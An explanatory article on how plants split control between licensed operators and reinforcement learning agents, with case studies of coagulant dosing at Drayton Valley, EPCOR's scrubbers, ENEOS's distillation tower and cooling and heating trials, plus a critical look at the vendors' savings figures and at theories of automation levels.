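# Dividing plant control between licensed operators and reinforcement learning agents

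## What does a plant operator decide, and what is already automatic?

A drinking-water treatment plant makes water from a river, lake or well safe to drink. Licensed operators, whom a public authority has certified to run a given class of plant, are in charge, while automatic controllers make most of the small adjustments. Some water, chemical and energy plants have added a learning agent, which is software that chooses control actions by reinforcement learning, improving its choices by trial and error against a numerical score. The agent makes fine adjustments, such as to chemical doses, and people set the targets and limits. How to divide the work between them depends a good deal on what the operators did before the plant added the agent.

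In May 2014, sediment in the North Saskatchewan River clogged the filters at Drayton Valley, a town in Alberta, Canada, and residents spent 10 days under a mandatory boil-water advisory, according to Global News' *Wainwright under boil water advisory*. The replacement plant filters through membranes and has a capacity of 18 million litres a day, according to the Town of Drayton Valley's *Water Treatment Plant*. It still needs the right dose of coagulant, the chemical that makes fine particles clump together, and that dose has to change when the river does. Alberta Innovates, which funded a trial of AI at the plant, warns that a wrong dose can clog the filters and that constantly changing river water makes the dose hard to calculate by hand. *Drayton Valley Coagulant Dosing Agent*, published by the vendor RL Core, reports that a learning agent now adjusts the dose within limits that the operators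 manage. Alberta Municipalities' *AI Optimizes Drayton Valley's Water Operations* reports a 13% cut in chemical use.

### From river to tap

At the start of treatment, screens remove debris, and some plants add potassium permanganate and activated carbon to reduce bad tastes and smells, as the City of Red Deer's *Water Treatment Process* explains for water from another Alberta river.

Coagulation comes next. The particles that cloud river water are too small to settle, and they repel one another because they carry the same electric charge. A coagulant, usually a salt of aluminium or iron, cancels the charge, and gentle stirring lets the particles collide and grow into clumps that a filter can catch. This reduces the load on the filter. Coagulation also helps the later disinfection by removing part of the organic matter in the water. Liu (2022), in *Improving Water Treatment Using Reinforcement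 Learning*, a master's thesis on the Drayton Valley plant, explains that some organic compounds react with chlorine and leave less of it free to disinfect.

The water then passes through the membrane, which holds back the clumps. Filtration matters most for organisms that chlorine does not kill. When turbidity (the cloudiness of the water) exceeded its limits in the Village of Girouxville, also in Alberta, the village named *Cryptosporidium*, a parasite whose cysts survive chlorine, as the major concern. Plants measure turbidity by shining light into the water and recording how much of it the particles scatter, in nephelometric turbidity units (NTU). High turbidity after the filter is a sign that particles, and perhaps cysts, are getting through.

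Dirt builds up on a filter as it runs. Backwashing pushes clean water backward through the filter and flushes the dirt to a drain. The City of Calgary backwashes its filters every 60 to 72 hours, and membranes need it far more often. Backwashing too rarely lets the membrane foul, while backwashing too often wastes treated water and electricity.

Disinfection, usually with chlorine, kills or disables most of the bacteria and viruses that remain. Chlorine takes time to work, so plants hold the water in a reservoir before pumping it out. They leave some chlorine in the water to protect it in the pipes.

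### The layers of control

At the bottom of a plant's control system are sensors, which measure things like pressure, flow and acidity, and actuators, the pumps, valves and mixers that change something. A controller connects the two. The standard kind is the PID controller (the letters stand for proportional, integral and derivative). It works on the error $e(t)$, which is the setpoint, the target value that someone has entered, minus the sensor's reading at time $t$. From the error it computes the command $u(t)$ that goes to the actuator:

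$$u(t) = K_p\,e(t) + K_i\int_0^t e(s)\,ds + K_d\,\frac{de(t)}{dt}$$

Suppose a dosing pump should deliver 5 millilitres a minute and is delivering 4. The proportional term, $K_p e(t)$, speeds the pump up in proportion to the current gap. By itself it tends to leave a small steady gap, because the push fades as the gap closes. The integral term adds up the gap over time and keeps growing until the gap is gone. The derivative term responds to how fast the gap is changing and reduces the command as the flow nears its target, which limits overshoot. Engineers choose the three constants when they commission the plant. The formula doesn't include river conditions, and the constants can become badly matched to the equipment over the years.

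Supervisory software sits above the PID controllers. It collects and stores readings, raises alarms, runs timed sequences and gives the operator a screen for entering setpoints. The operator works at the level above the software, planning for the day or the season how much water to make, when to take a filter out of service and how much margin to keep during the spring melt. Drayton Valley draws its water from a gated reservoir beside the river, so somebody there presumably also decides when to let river water in.

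An interlock is a fixed automatic action that stops or blocks equipment when conditions are dangerous, for example by cutting off a chemical pump when no water is flowing past it. It has to work whatever setpoint a person or program has entered.

Low-level control, the frequent adjustment of doses, flows, speeds and valves to carry out a set plan, was largely automatic before anyone tried a learning agent. The Great Lakes–Upper Mississippi River Board (2007), a standards body for ten US states and Ontario, already had a policy on surface-water plants that run unattended. The next edition of its standards, *Recommended Standards for Water Works* (2012), since superseded, called for full-time operators at factory-built surface-water plants unless the authorities had approved an automation plan, and for full manual override in either case. The *Wisconsin Administrative Code* calls for alarms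 when the chemical feed runs above or below its desired range, and for a daily operator visit. Licensing law adds more rules, but rules like these are written for plants where nobody touches the controls for much of the day.

The experimental equipment at Drayton Valley ran in the same way, with a clock driving the whole sequence. According to Liu, the equipment cycled about 34 times a day through standby, 20 minutes of production, a 90-second backwash, a drain and a short second production run, with a membrane test at about 4:30 each morning.

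The coagulant dose was the exception. The pump delivered it automatically, but an operator chose it using a jar test, which involves adding a different dose to each of several samples of the incoming water and seeing which comes out clearest. Software then converts the chosen dose into a pumping rate, and operators tend to add extra in case the river changes before the next test. The new question is therefore mostly who chooses the setpoints and how often they may change.

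The equipment responds the same way whether an operator or an agent chooses the setting. Liu's agent wrote numbers into the same control system that the operators used, but at first it wrote them to the wrong place, a setting for the maximum permitted dose. The pump ran at 10 millilitres a minute multiplied by the requested dose and divided by that maximum, so lowering the maximum raised the dose. Liu fixed the bug, but it is a warning that a limit stored as an editable number is much weaker than an interlock.

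### Seconds, days and months

Most published research on Drayton Valley comes from a small pilot plant inside the main building. The pilot takes in the same water and uses the same treatment steps as the main plant, but its treated water goes down the drain, so an experiment cannot make anyone ill. Researchers also added many sensors that normal plants do not have, according to the University of Alberta's *AI pilot project aims to make water treatment greener, more efficient* (2020).

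The pilot reports 480 values every second, or more than 31 million rows of data a year, according to *GVFs in the real world* (Janjua, Shah and colleagues, 2023). This is less information than it sounds, because Liu counts setpoints and internal states as "sensors" along with the real instruments, and the instruments for acidity, turbidity and organic carbon take a new measurement only every five minutes. When Janjua and colleagues removed the channels that never changed, 185 were left. Coblin, Wang and colleagues (2026) also dropped channels with persistent gaps and worked with 142 inputs in *Dynamics Models for Offline Hyperparameter Selection in Real-World RL*.

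The decisions are made at very different intervals. The mixing speed in the pretreatment tank can change continuously, and backwashes come several times a day. The coagulant dose usually changes no more than once a day, and the decision to install a new membrane comes up roughly once a year. The effects also take different lengths of time to appear. A change of dose alters the pressure on the membrane within 30 minutes, while too much coagulant can degrade the filter over months. In one of Liu's tests, the dose went from zero to the pump's maximum, and the organic-carbon reading after the filter began to move about half an hour later and levelled off after about three hours.

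The river's water quality changes with the seasons. In deep winter, clean water flows under the ice. The spring melt brings mud and organic matter, and early summer rain can bring a second and a third surge. Some changes are much quicker. On 31 May 2022, the turbidity of the water feeding the membrane behaved quite differently from the days just before. Such changes are the best argument for adjusting the dose more often than a daily jar test allows. The buffer that operators add in effect compensates for not being able to do so.

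### Reinforcement learning, with the dose as the example

Liu set up coagulant dosing on the pilot as a reinforcement learning problem whose parts illustrate the standard terms.

The *state* is the plant's situation at a given moment. Liu represented it with twelve items: the current dose, the temperature, three flow rates, turbidity and organic carbon at three points each, and the operating mode. An *action* is what the agent may do about it. Here it could raise the dose by 0.5 millilitres a minute, lower it by as much, or leave it alone, within a range from 0 to 10. The *reward* is the number that the agent is trained to maximise over time, and Liu built it from three parts:

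$$R = A(\text{turbidity}) + B(\text{organic carbon}) + C(\text{dose})$$

$A$ is zero while the filtered water stays below 0.1 NTU. It drops to −5 at 0.1 NTU and falls by about 11 more for each further 0.1 NTU. $B$ penalises organic carbon, which the instrument gauges by the share of ultraviolet light that passes through the water. It is zero when that share is above 90% and increasingly negative below. $C$ subtracts 0.1 for each millilitre a minute of coagulant. Turbidity of 0.2 NTU therefore lowers the total by about 16 points, while running the pump flat out lowers it by 1. An agent that maximises the total will use coagulant freely to keep the water clear, as the designers intended.

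However, designers can leave requirements out of the reward. Liu's first reward covered only turbidity and dose. The trial took place in the winter of 2021, when the river was clean enough to meet the turbidity limit without coagulant, and in all five runs the agent cut the dose to zero. This was the best possible answer under that reward, but the reward had no term for free chlorine, which the rules control strictly. Liu learned of the omission from the plant's engineers and operators and added the organic-carbon term as a rough stand-in, since the pilot has no sensor for free chlorine in the filtered water.

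A *policy* is the agent's rule for turning sensor readings into actions. A good one has to look past the next reading, so the agent works with the return, the sum of all later rewards with distant ones counting for less:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. The *value* of a state, $v(s)$, is the return that the agent can expect from there if it keeps to its policy. Nobody supplies these values. The agent starts with guesses and corrects them after each step by computing

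$$\delta_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma\, v(S_{t+1}) - v(S_t)$$

The estimate for the earlier state goes up a little if $\delta_t$ is positive, meaning things went better than that estimate implied, and goes down if $\delta_t$ is negative. Many methods, including those Liu used, apply the same correction to estimates for each action in each state, and the policy then mostly picks the action with the highest estimate.

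Delay makes this hard. Liu's agent acted every three seconds, and its first action took about 600 steps to visibly affect the filtered water. With a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.99, as in the first trial, a reward 600 steps away counts for about 0.25% as much as an immediate one. After Liu added organic carbon to the reward, an agent acting every three seconds showed no improvement in about 10 hours. The reward rose when actions were three minutes apart, but Liu had time for only one run and cautions that luck or cleaner river water might explain the rise.

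Learning by trial and error on a live plant is slow and can be risky, so it makes sense to start from past records. These contain only the doses that operators chose, so if operators nearly always added extra as a buffer, the records will contain little evidence of what a smaller dose would have done. A simulator would help, but none exists for this plant. Coblin and colleagues built a substitute from the records, which finds past moments similar to the present one and continues with what followed them. It produced realistic sequences of membrane pressure 30,000 steps long, but its results for other sensors were weaker. The neural networks they compared it with tended to break down after 50 to 100 steps. They used the substitute to choose settings for an agent that only predicts sensor readings and doesn't control the plant, so its value for control has not yet been shown.

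The plant's sensors also don't record some things that affect it, such as rain upstream, snow in the hills, runoff from a farm that has changed its practices, or a fire in town that suddenly draws down the supply. Because of this *partial observability*, the same readings can come before quite different futures, and a relationship that the agent learned in March may fail in May. Memory is part of the remedy. Janjua and colleagues gave their program a running average of each sensor's recent readings along with its current value.

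The other part is *online learning*, which means changing the policy or its predictions while the agent is in service. Janjua and colleagues tested this on predictions alone, by replaying recorded data in order. They trained two copies of a program on data from November 2022, then ran both on the first week of December, with one copy still learning and the other frozen. Both copies' predictions were far off at first, and only the copy that kept learning closed the gap. The frozen program did well in an easier test, where it trained on four days of data and predicted the next day. Online learning seems to be worthwhile when conditions have changed since the training data was collected, as they regularly do on a river. It also means that the software controlling the dose in May differs slightly from the version somebody checked in March.

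### An invented dosing problem

A hypothetical plant doses its river water with coagulant at 10 milligrams per litre (mg/L). The operator had one chance a day to adjust the dose, but a learning agent may adjust it every 5 minutes, or up to 288 times a day. A change in dose takes about 30 minutes to affect the membrane pressure.

Suppose the river turns muddy at 14:00 in this invented plant and the membrane pressure starts to climb. A crude rule that added 0.5 mg/L of coagulant every 5 minutes until the pressure responded would reach 13 mg/L at 14:25, 5 minutes before its first step took effect. If 11 mg/L was enough, the rule has overshot by 2 mg/L, and the full effect won't show in the pressure for another half hour. A well-trained agent can avoid this because its value estimates can account for doses still moving through the tank. With $\gamma$ at 0.99, a reward six steps (30 minutes) ahead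 keeps 94% of its weight. Slow harm is harder to catch. If the extra coagulant wears out the membrane over several months, the agent will have made about 288 decisions a day in that time, and the half-hour pressure readings may never show which ones caused the damage.

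## How do plants that use learning agents divide the work now?

Several plants now run a learning agent in closed loop, meaning that its actions take effect without a person approving each one. Those with published figures include the drinking-water plant at Drayton Valley, a wastewater plant in Edmonton and a chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan. Researchers have also run shorter, more carefully measured experiments on the cooling of commercial buildings and on a factory's heating network. People set the targets and limits at all of these sites. The sites differ more in how people handed control to the agent and in what they compared it with afterwards.

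### Drayton Valley

Work at Drayton Valley began on the small pilot plant, and in 2020 the project's engineers said that a person would make the final decision. The project brought in the main plant gradually. *ISL Adapt* (2021, updated October 2023), an article from the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute (Amii), describes a second team that worked with the main plant's records. The team used these records to build a simulator of the main plant (the pilot still has none) and began training agents in it. An early finding was that the plant could skip some membrane cleanings, which would save energy and yield more water without shortening the membranes' life.

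According to Alberta Innovates' *AI makes a splash in water treatment optimization* (2024), the trial still used the miniature plant in March 2024. *The very boring ways AI is actually changing the world* (Hemmadi, 2025) reported that by June 2025 AI was "at the controls" for the water that reaches residents, adjusting the amount of chemical and how often the plant washed its filters.

This is close to the division that Liu proposed in 2022. The agent would make the decisions that come up every few minutes or hours, and people would choose the operating mode for the coming week and decide when to replace a filter. The software now runs on servers at the plant. Besides setting its limits, the operators list the sensors it reads and the settings it may change, and they specify its reward, according to RL Core's *Deployment & Integration*. Writing the reward is a lot to ask of them, since Liu's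 first version left out chlorine. Presumably the operators say what matters and the company's engineers turn it into a formula.

How the agent got from the pilot to the town's supply is less clear. RL Core's June 2026 press release, *RLCore Unveils RLTune*, says that operators can extend an agent's autonomy in increments as their trust grows and can override it at any time. The company's accounts of Drayton Valley don't say whether, or for how long, the agent ran in advisory mode, where it recommends an action and a person decides.

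RL Core reports the 13% saving as a cut in chemical use in one place and a cut in chemical cost in another. The two are equal only if the price held steady. Both compare the agent with the operators' own dosing in 2025. Alberta Municipalities also reports a 15% cut in the water wasted during backwashing, but it still calls the project a pilot and describes the gains as "possible".

RL Core also reports that the plant's average response time fell from 12 hours to 1 hour. The company calls this a 95% reduction, though it works out at 92%, and doesn't define "response time". If the term means the delay between a change in the river and a change in the dose, a daily jar test would produce a delay of about 12 hours, because the next test is on average half a day away when the river changes. Any automatic controller that measured the river water every hour or two would remove most of that delay,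 so the figure supports adjusting the dose more often but not using reinforcement learning in particular.

A second agent varies the flow and duration of each membrane backwash, according to RL Core's *Drayton Valley Backwash Agent*. The measure of success is permeability, or how much water passes through each square metre of membrane per hour at a given pressure. Over ten months, permeability rose from 11 units below the baseline to 32 above, which RL Core reports as a 25% increase. The company suggests that this may postpone a $3 million membrane replacement, saving $300,000 for each extra year, but it will be some time before anyone can confirm that.

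The baseline was a parallel line of membranes in the same plant, a sensible choice because both lines receive the same river water on the same day. However, according to the caption on RL Core's chart, an agent from ISL, the engineering firm that built the plant, was active on the baseline until September 2025. For part of the period, the chart therefore compares two companies' agents, so it is weak evidence of how either would do against an operator.

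### EPCOR's odour scrubbers

EPCOR, a utility in Edmonton, uses an RL Core agent at a wastewater plant. Sewage gives off hydrogen sulphide, which smells of rotten eggs, and a wet scrubber removes it by washing the air with a chemical solution. RL Core's *How Smart Process Automation Cut Wastewater Chemical Costs By $75,000 Annually* describes how the agent adjusts three scrubber setpoints: the acidity of the solution, its oxidation-reduction potential (roughly, how strongly it can break the gas down) and the flow of water. Previously, staff followed manual procedures with fixed, cautious doses.

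RL Core's home page lists a 47% cut in scrubber chemicals at EPCOR. It also lists a 14.6% cut in backwashing "for ultrafiltration", in a sentence that ends with improved scrubber efficiency at EPCOR. The 14.6% figure almost certainly belongs to Drayton Valley. Scrubbers don't have membranes to backwash, while Drayton Valley uses ultrafiltration, which is a membrane process, and 14.6% rounds to the 15% that Alberta Municipalities reports for the town.

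The case study gives a different saving, about 25% or $75,000 a year, and doesn't name the plant. A trade directory, Water Equipment Registry's *RLCore*, attributes the same 25% to EPCOR's Gold Bar plant and says the $75,000 is per scrubber. If so, each scrubber previously used about $300,000 of chemicals a year, and a 47% cut would have saved $141,000. The two percentages can't both describe the same chemicals over the same period. The 47% may refer to a single chemical or to a later period with larger savings, but RL Core doesn't explain the difference.

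There is a similar difficulty with performance. RL Core says that the agent holds the scrubbers' removal efficiency "safely above the 90% threshold", but the directory gives a median of 90.2%, against about 81% under the old procedures. Half the readings were therefore at or below 90.2%, and quite a few probably fell short of 90%. That would still be a clear improvement if the directory is right, but it is weak evidence, and EPCOR's own published statements are more general. Nathaniel Papay, a senior manager at EPCOR, credits the agent with savings on chemicals and better adaptation to changing loads, and says that operators have kept "transparency and control".

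A mistake at Gold Bar would also matter less than one at Drayton Valley. According to EPCOR's *Gold Bar odour action plan*, people begin to notice hydrogen sulphide at 6 to 10 parts per billion, while the legal limit for workers over an eight-hour shift is 10,000 parts per billion. Neighbours would complain long before anyone came to harm. Good results with odour scrubbers therefore only modestly support giving an agent the same freedom with drinking water.

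### The developers' "operator intern"

In WaterWorld's *RLCore launches reinforcement learning tool for water system optimization*, Martha White, a co-founder of RL Core, compares the agent to "a very focused operator intern". White argues that nobody has time to sit at a terminal and change a dosing rate every five minutes, so the agent does work that operators weren't doing. Manual control is always available. Ganesh Rao, the chief executive, gives the example of a football game, where the operator knows that a game is on and that demand will rise, but the agent doesn't.

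The comparison with an intern fits the narrowness of the agent's job, but it fits supervision less well, because an intern learns from a supervisor's corrections. White says the agent does not learn directly from what operators do when they take over. It picks up their habits indirectly, from the year or two of past records it is trained on before it starts. An operator who overrides the agent before every football game may have to keep doing so.

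Agents also may not always work alongside operators. Liu's thesis says that automation is not about replacing people, and that operators would still monitor the process and intervene. It also presents fully automated plants as a way to bring clean water to places that have no full-time operator. Such a plant may have nobody in the building to take manual control. RL Core's present customers do have operators, and Shelley Terry, who manages infrastructure for Drayton Valley, says in the company's press release that automation frees their time for "higher-value work".

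The company still operates in few plants. Amii's *From Research to Reality* reports three water and wastewater plants in Alberta and British Columbia, with efficiency gains of 10–20% a year. RL Core claims in a press release that live deployments have improved chemical and energy use by 15–25%, but its own figure for Drayton Valley is lower, at 13%. Rao told WaterWorld about a new customer whose power bill is about $250,000 a month. A simulation predicts savings of 15% or 20% there, and Rao said that even 5% would be welcome.

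### ENEOS Materials at Yokkaichi

The fullest account of a handover comes from a chemical plant in Yokkaichi, where ENEOS Materials distills butadiene to purify it for making synthetic rubber. Most of the process was already automatic, but at one tower operators still adjusted two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* reports a talk on the project by Yoshiro Sakura, a production technology manager at the company. He said ENEOS did not want to replace conventional controllers where they worked well, and looked for a job that still needed frequent action by operators.

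The project started in August 2020 with Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of control systems. The partners built a simulator of the process and trained the agent in it, so the agent's early mistakes did not affect the real plant. Engineers then checked, among other things, whether control was stable, what the agent did at times when problems had occurred, and whether veteran operators were satisfied with its instructions (Yokogawa, 2022). If the agent's behaviour was hard to explain, or the energy saving was unclear, the team went back to training.

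The agent then spent six months in advisory mode. Operators reviewed each recommendation and typed the settings they accepted into the control system themselves. At the usual pace of one adjustment every 15 minutes, this would come to about 17,000 recommendations before the agent moved a valve on its own. Sakura said that the long review helped operators understand and trust the agent. Neither ENEOS nor Yokogawa reports how many recommendations the operators rejected, or whether that number fell over the six months.

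The agent ran the valves for 840 hours, from 17 January to 21 February 2022. Operators would have made 3,360 rounds of adjustments in that time. According to Sakura, nobody took manual control and no product fell outside its specification. Yokogawa reported slightly more loosely the following month that "basically, no human intervention was required". The operators watched the process and could stop the agent at any time. Fixed rules limited what it could do, the existing alarms and interlocks stayed in place, and the partners had planned how to respond if the AI system malfunctioned.

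After a maintenance shutdown, the test resumed and ran for most of a year, during which the outdoor temperature varied by about 40°C. ENEOS then formally adopted the agent, as Yokogawa (2023) announced in March. Yokogawa reports that steam use and carbon dioxide emissions were 40% lower than under manual control. According to a footnote, the baseline is only the steam the plant previously used to maintain the liquid level in the tower, so the plant's total steam use will have fallen by much less.

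According to Sakura, by September 2026 the agent had been in use for more than four years, through regular shutdowns and without problems related to the model. Those four years must include the field test, since formal adoption came only three and a half years earlier. This section does not assess what can be concluded about rare events from 840 hours or four years without a failure.

ENEOS also kept the same control model after modifying the plant during a shutdown, so the policy that operators reviewed for six months apparently still controls the valves. RL Core's agents keep learning during operation, so a review of that length would not cover everything they did afterwards. But with a fixed policy, someone has to notice when it no longer suits the plant.

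### Cooling and heating experiments

Before these deployments, a team from DeepMind, Google and the equipment maker Trane tested a learning agent on the cooling plants of a university campus and of a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes the agent, which chose new settings every five minutes, including water temperatures, flows and the number of pumps and cooling towers to run. Its reward was the negative of the energy used. Comfort and safety requirements were set as limits, which the team worked out with Trane and the facility managers.

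The team wrote fixed rules for the number of chillers, the machines that do the refrigeration, and left the remaining settings to the agent. A chiller should not switch on or off more than once every two hours, so decisions about chillers require planning much further ahead than the 5 to 15 minutes needed for most of the other settings.

Control passed to the agent only when an operator of the building's management system flipped a switch. It passed back automatically if the agent broke a limit by more than a set tolerance or could not find a permitted action. Trane or the developers could also stop the agent by hand. After a stop, a person at Trane had to flip the switch again.

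The comparison sets this work apart. The agent and Trane's standard automatic program ran on alternate days for three months at each site. The researchers excluded the first two hours after every switch, so that one controller's lingering effects would not count for or against the other, and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperature and cooling demand. They had also tuned the standard program beforehand, which made it harder to beat. The agent used 9% less energy at the university and 13% less at the mixed-use building, and kept to the comfort limits about as well as the standard program did. The savings were smaller in hot weather and at high demand, probably because equipment running near its maximum leaves the controller fewer choices.

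The project also had the same problem with old records as coagulant dosing. The standard program had repeated many of the same settings every day, and a model trained on its data tended to ignore the settings altogether. The researchers eventually trained the agent only on data from its own time in control, although they had about ten times as much from the standard program.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes this work as two live field experiments "rather than a broad durable rollout". It also does not count Google's better-known data-centre cooling as reinforcement learning, for lack of a public primary source confirming the type of controller.

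*The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) reports a less favorable result for an agent that ran the high-temperature heating network at the ETA Research Factory, a test site in Germany. Every three minutes, the agent chose one of three settings for each of two combined heat and power units, a boiler and a heat store. The existing controllers still handled pumps, valves and temperatures. If the temperature in a buffer tank left its permitted range, the old rule-based controller took over until it was back in range. The agent then resumed without anyone's approval, whereas Trane's staff had to approve the cooling agent's return.

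In 90 simulated days the agent cut operating costs from 8.8 to 7.2 cents per kilowatt-hour, or 18%. In three days on the real network, operating costs were 8.6 cents under the agent and 8.3 under the rule-based controller. The heat supply's shortfall from its target measured 3.5 kelvin under the agent and 1.1 under the rules, although the agent had done slightly better than the rules in simulation. Its emissions were about 1% lower. The agent ran stably, but it did so by repeatedly switching the heat store between charging and discharging and leaving one of the two power units idle, and it made no use of swings in the electricity price.

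Over a two-day check, the simulator's totals for electricity and gas came within 6% and 5% of the measured values. The trial lasted only three days and the two controllers started from different tank temperatures, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain. Even so, a plant that approved this agent on its simulated results would have paid slightly more for a worse heat supply. ENEOS also trained its agent in a simulator, but then had operators check the recommendations against the real tower for six months.

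### How far the figures can be compared

| Site | What the agent adjusts | How control passed | Result | Compared with | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drayton Valley | Coagulant dose, backwashing | Pilot, then main plant; stages unpublished | 13% less chemical, 15% less backwash water | Operators' dosing in 2025; no baseline given for the water | RL Core and Alberta Municipalities |
| EPCOR | Three scrubber setpoints | Unpublished | 25% or 47% less chemical | Manual procedures (for the 25%) | RL Core |
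| ENEOS | Two valves | Simulator, review, six months of advice, closed loop | 40% less steam for the task | Manual control | Yokogawa |
| Commercial cooling | Temperatures, flows, pumps, towers | Operator's switch, on alternate days | 9% and 13% less energy | Tuned automatic program | Luo and colleagues |
| Heating network | Two power units, boiler, heat store | Simulator, then real network | About 4% higher cost, worse heat supply | Rule-based controller | Lademann and colleagues |

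Most of the favorable results in the table come from people with something to sell or a purchase to justify. Yokogawa sponsored the Control Global article, and many of the researchers on the cooling project worked for Trane or Google. Hemmadi's article is independent journalism and supports the description of how work is divided at Drayton Valley, but it contains no measurements of the savings there. The heating network is the only case where academic researchers compared the agent with an ordinary controller on real equipment, and the agent performed worse. The other figures may still be accurate. The cooling researchers explained their method in enough detail for a reader to judge it, and ENEOS has kept its agent running for years, which it would be unlikely to do if the agent made bad product.

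The different baselines are a bigger obstacle. ENEOS compared its agent with people turning valves by hand, while the campus already had a well-tuned automatic program, so savings of 40% and 9% don't show that the ENEOS agent is much better. Any automation that monitors a plant around the clock would produce some of the gain over manual control. Yokogawa says conventional methods could not handle the ENEOS tower. The question is more open at Drayton Valley, where a simple rule that raised the coagulant dose whenever turbidity rose might achieve a good part of the 13%. Neither RL Core nor Alberta Municipalities reports a comparison with such a rule.

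Timing can also distort a comparison. RL Core's *The RL Tune Architecture* describes a standard evaluation with up to two weeks of baseline control, followed by AI control until week 26. On a river like the North Saskatchewan, a two-week baseline in February would measure how much coagulant operators use in clean winter water, while the agent would have to treat the spring melt. This would bias the comparison against the agent, and starting in June would bias it in the agent's favor. Alternating days, as in the cooling experiment, would remove most of this bias for coagulant, because the treated water responds to a new dose within about three hours and the plant could exclude those hours. Alternating days would not work for membrane wear, which builds up over months. The parallel line at Drayton Valley is the better design for measuring that, provided that operators run the other line.

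The most serious gap is the lack of counts of operator interventions. ENEOS reports no interventions over 35 days but gives no number for the four years since. Luo and colleagues mention that the building's system sometimes removed the agent from control, without saying how often. RL Core's published results for Drayton Valley and EPCOR contain no counts. Without them, a saving of 13% could come from an agent that doses the water all year, or from one that operators switch off whenever the river turns muddy. In the second case, the operators would still be doing the hardest part of the job, with less practice at it than before.

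## Which decisions suit a learning agent, and which suit a person?

Engineers first tackled this kind of question in air traffic control. In 1951 a group led by the American psychologist Paul Fitts published 11 statements about what people and machines each do better, as de Winter and Dodou explain in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (2011). The group thought people were better at noticing faint sights and sounds, recognising patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts from long ago, reasoning from particular cases to general rules, and exercising judgement. It thought the machines of the time were better at responding quickly and applying force smoothly, doing repetitive work, holding information briefly and then erasing it, deduction and calculation, and doing many things at once.

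On this list, changing a coagulant dose every few minutes clearly suits a machine, and noticing that the river smells odd suits a person. Parts of the list are now out of date, because learning agents can recognise patterns and reason from cases to rules, abilities that Fitts's group reserved for people. The group did warn that nobody could foresee what later machines would do.

### Levels and stages of automation

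The list assigns each task to either a person or a machine. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, who were studying remotely controlled undersea vehicles, proposed a ten-level scale instead. At level 1 a person does everything. At level 4 the computer suggests an action, at level 5 it carries out the suggestion if the person approves, at level 7 it acts and then tells the person, and at level 10 it acts without consulting anyone. A learning agent in advisory mode is at about level 4.

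Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) added that a single job can be at several levels at once. They divided it into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do and carrying out the decision. In the invented plant that doses its river water at 10 mg/L, the stages look like this:

- **Acquiring information:** instruments report the river's turbidity and the pressure on the membrane, and the operator adds whatever the instruments miss.
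- **Analysing it:** the operator's jar test shows which dose clears today's water. The agent instead estimates how each possible dose will affect the coming hours.
- **Deciding:** someone or something picks 10 mg/L or 10.5.
- **Carrying it out:** the pump changes speed, as it did automatically before the plant had an agent.

The agent therefore changes mainly the two middle stages, and the plant could automate one without the other. The software might display forecasts of the membrane pressure at three doses and leave the choice to the operator. That would give the operator most of the software's information about the river, but it would not help much if the dose needed changing every five minutes all night.

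A single scale also implies that people lose control as machines gain it. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) describes the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman's argument that human and machine control can vary separately, and that designers should often aim for high levels of both. An operator who sets the limits and can stop the agent at any time might have more control over the dose than one who could adjust it only once a day. That control is real only if the operator can still tell when to use it. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study how people work with automation, agree with a colleague that models of levels and stages may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. The stages are still useful for specifying what a plant has automated.

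### Does dividing up the tasks make sense at all?

Some critics object to comparing people with machines at all. In 1963, Nehemiah Jordan accepted that the facts in Fitts's list were correct but argued that the comparison requires an engineer to describe the person's work in a machine's terms. Once the description is exact enough, he reasoned, somebody can build a machine that does the work better, so the method always ends in replacing the person. Jordan thought people and machines complemented each other and that engineers overlooked this by comparing them.

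Dekker and Woods (2002) make a more practical objection in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?* (MABA-MABA stands for "men are better at, machines are better at"). They argue that automation changes how people work, so an engineer can't automate one task and expect the rest of the job to stay the same. They would rather ask how to make people and automation work well together.

For example, suppose an agent sets the dose at the invented plant and the operator stops doing a daily jar test. The operator still has to keep the agent's instruments clean, check its limits before the spring melt and work out why the dose rose overnight. Janjua and colleagues show that moisture and dirt make the sensors at Drayton Valley noisy, and that the readings settle only after operators clean the sensors by hand. A dirty turbidity meter is a nuisance to somebody who is about to do a jar test anyway, but an agent that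 reads the meter every few minutes may respond to the dirt as if the river had changed.

De Winter and Dodou defend the list, though Fitts himself later called the effort "trivial and somewhat misleading". They argue that the list captures the main regularity in automation, that engineers automate what machines do better, and that it still roughly matches the division of work in aviation and other fields. Theories of cooperation, in their view, list many things to consider without settling whether to automate a given task. That complaint is fair, since a plant manager who is offered an agent has to decide whether to buy it. But De Winter and Dodou concede a good deal by treating the list as a theory that explains decisions engineers have already made, and not as a guide to the next one.

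A plant can assess each task separately, then write down what new work handing it to an agent will create for the operators. Experience at water and chemical plants suggests five tests. A task suits a learning agent if it comes up too often for a person to handle, several variables interact, instruments can measure the objective, mistakes become visible before they do harm, and the existing controllers do it badly.

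### How often, and how many variables?

Frequent decisions suit an agent better than a person because they give the agent more to learn from and spare the person tedious work, such as adjusting a valve every 15 minutes all night. Dosing every 5 minutes gives the invented plant 105,120 decisions a year, a daily jar test gives 365, and replacing the membrane gives about one. An agent learning only from its own experience at that plant would need decades to see enough membrane replacements, and by then the manufacturer would be selling a different membrane. But frequency alone doesn't justify using an agent, because a PID controller acts even more often.

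An older study, *Understanding the Potential for Reinforcement Learning-Based WRRF Control Optimization* (Croll, Ikuma and colleagues, 2024), gives some evidence on interacting variables. It tested agents on Benchmark Simulation Model No. 1, a standard simulated wastewater plant. In wastewater plants, bacteria break down the pollution, and blowers supply them with oxygen. The agents' reward was the negative of a total cost made up of energy, sludge disposal and a charge for the pollution discharged.

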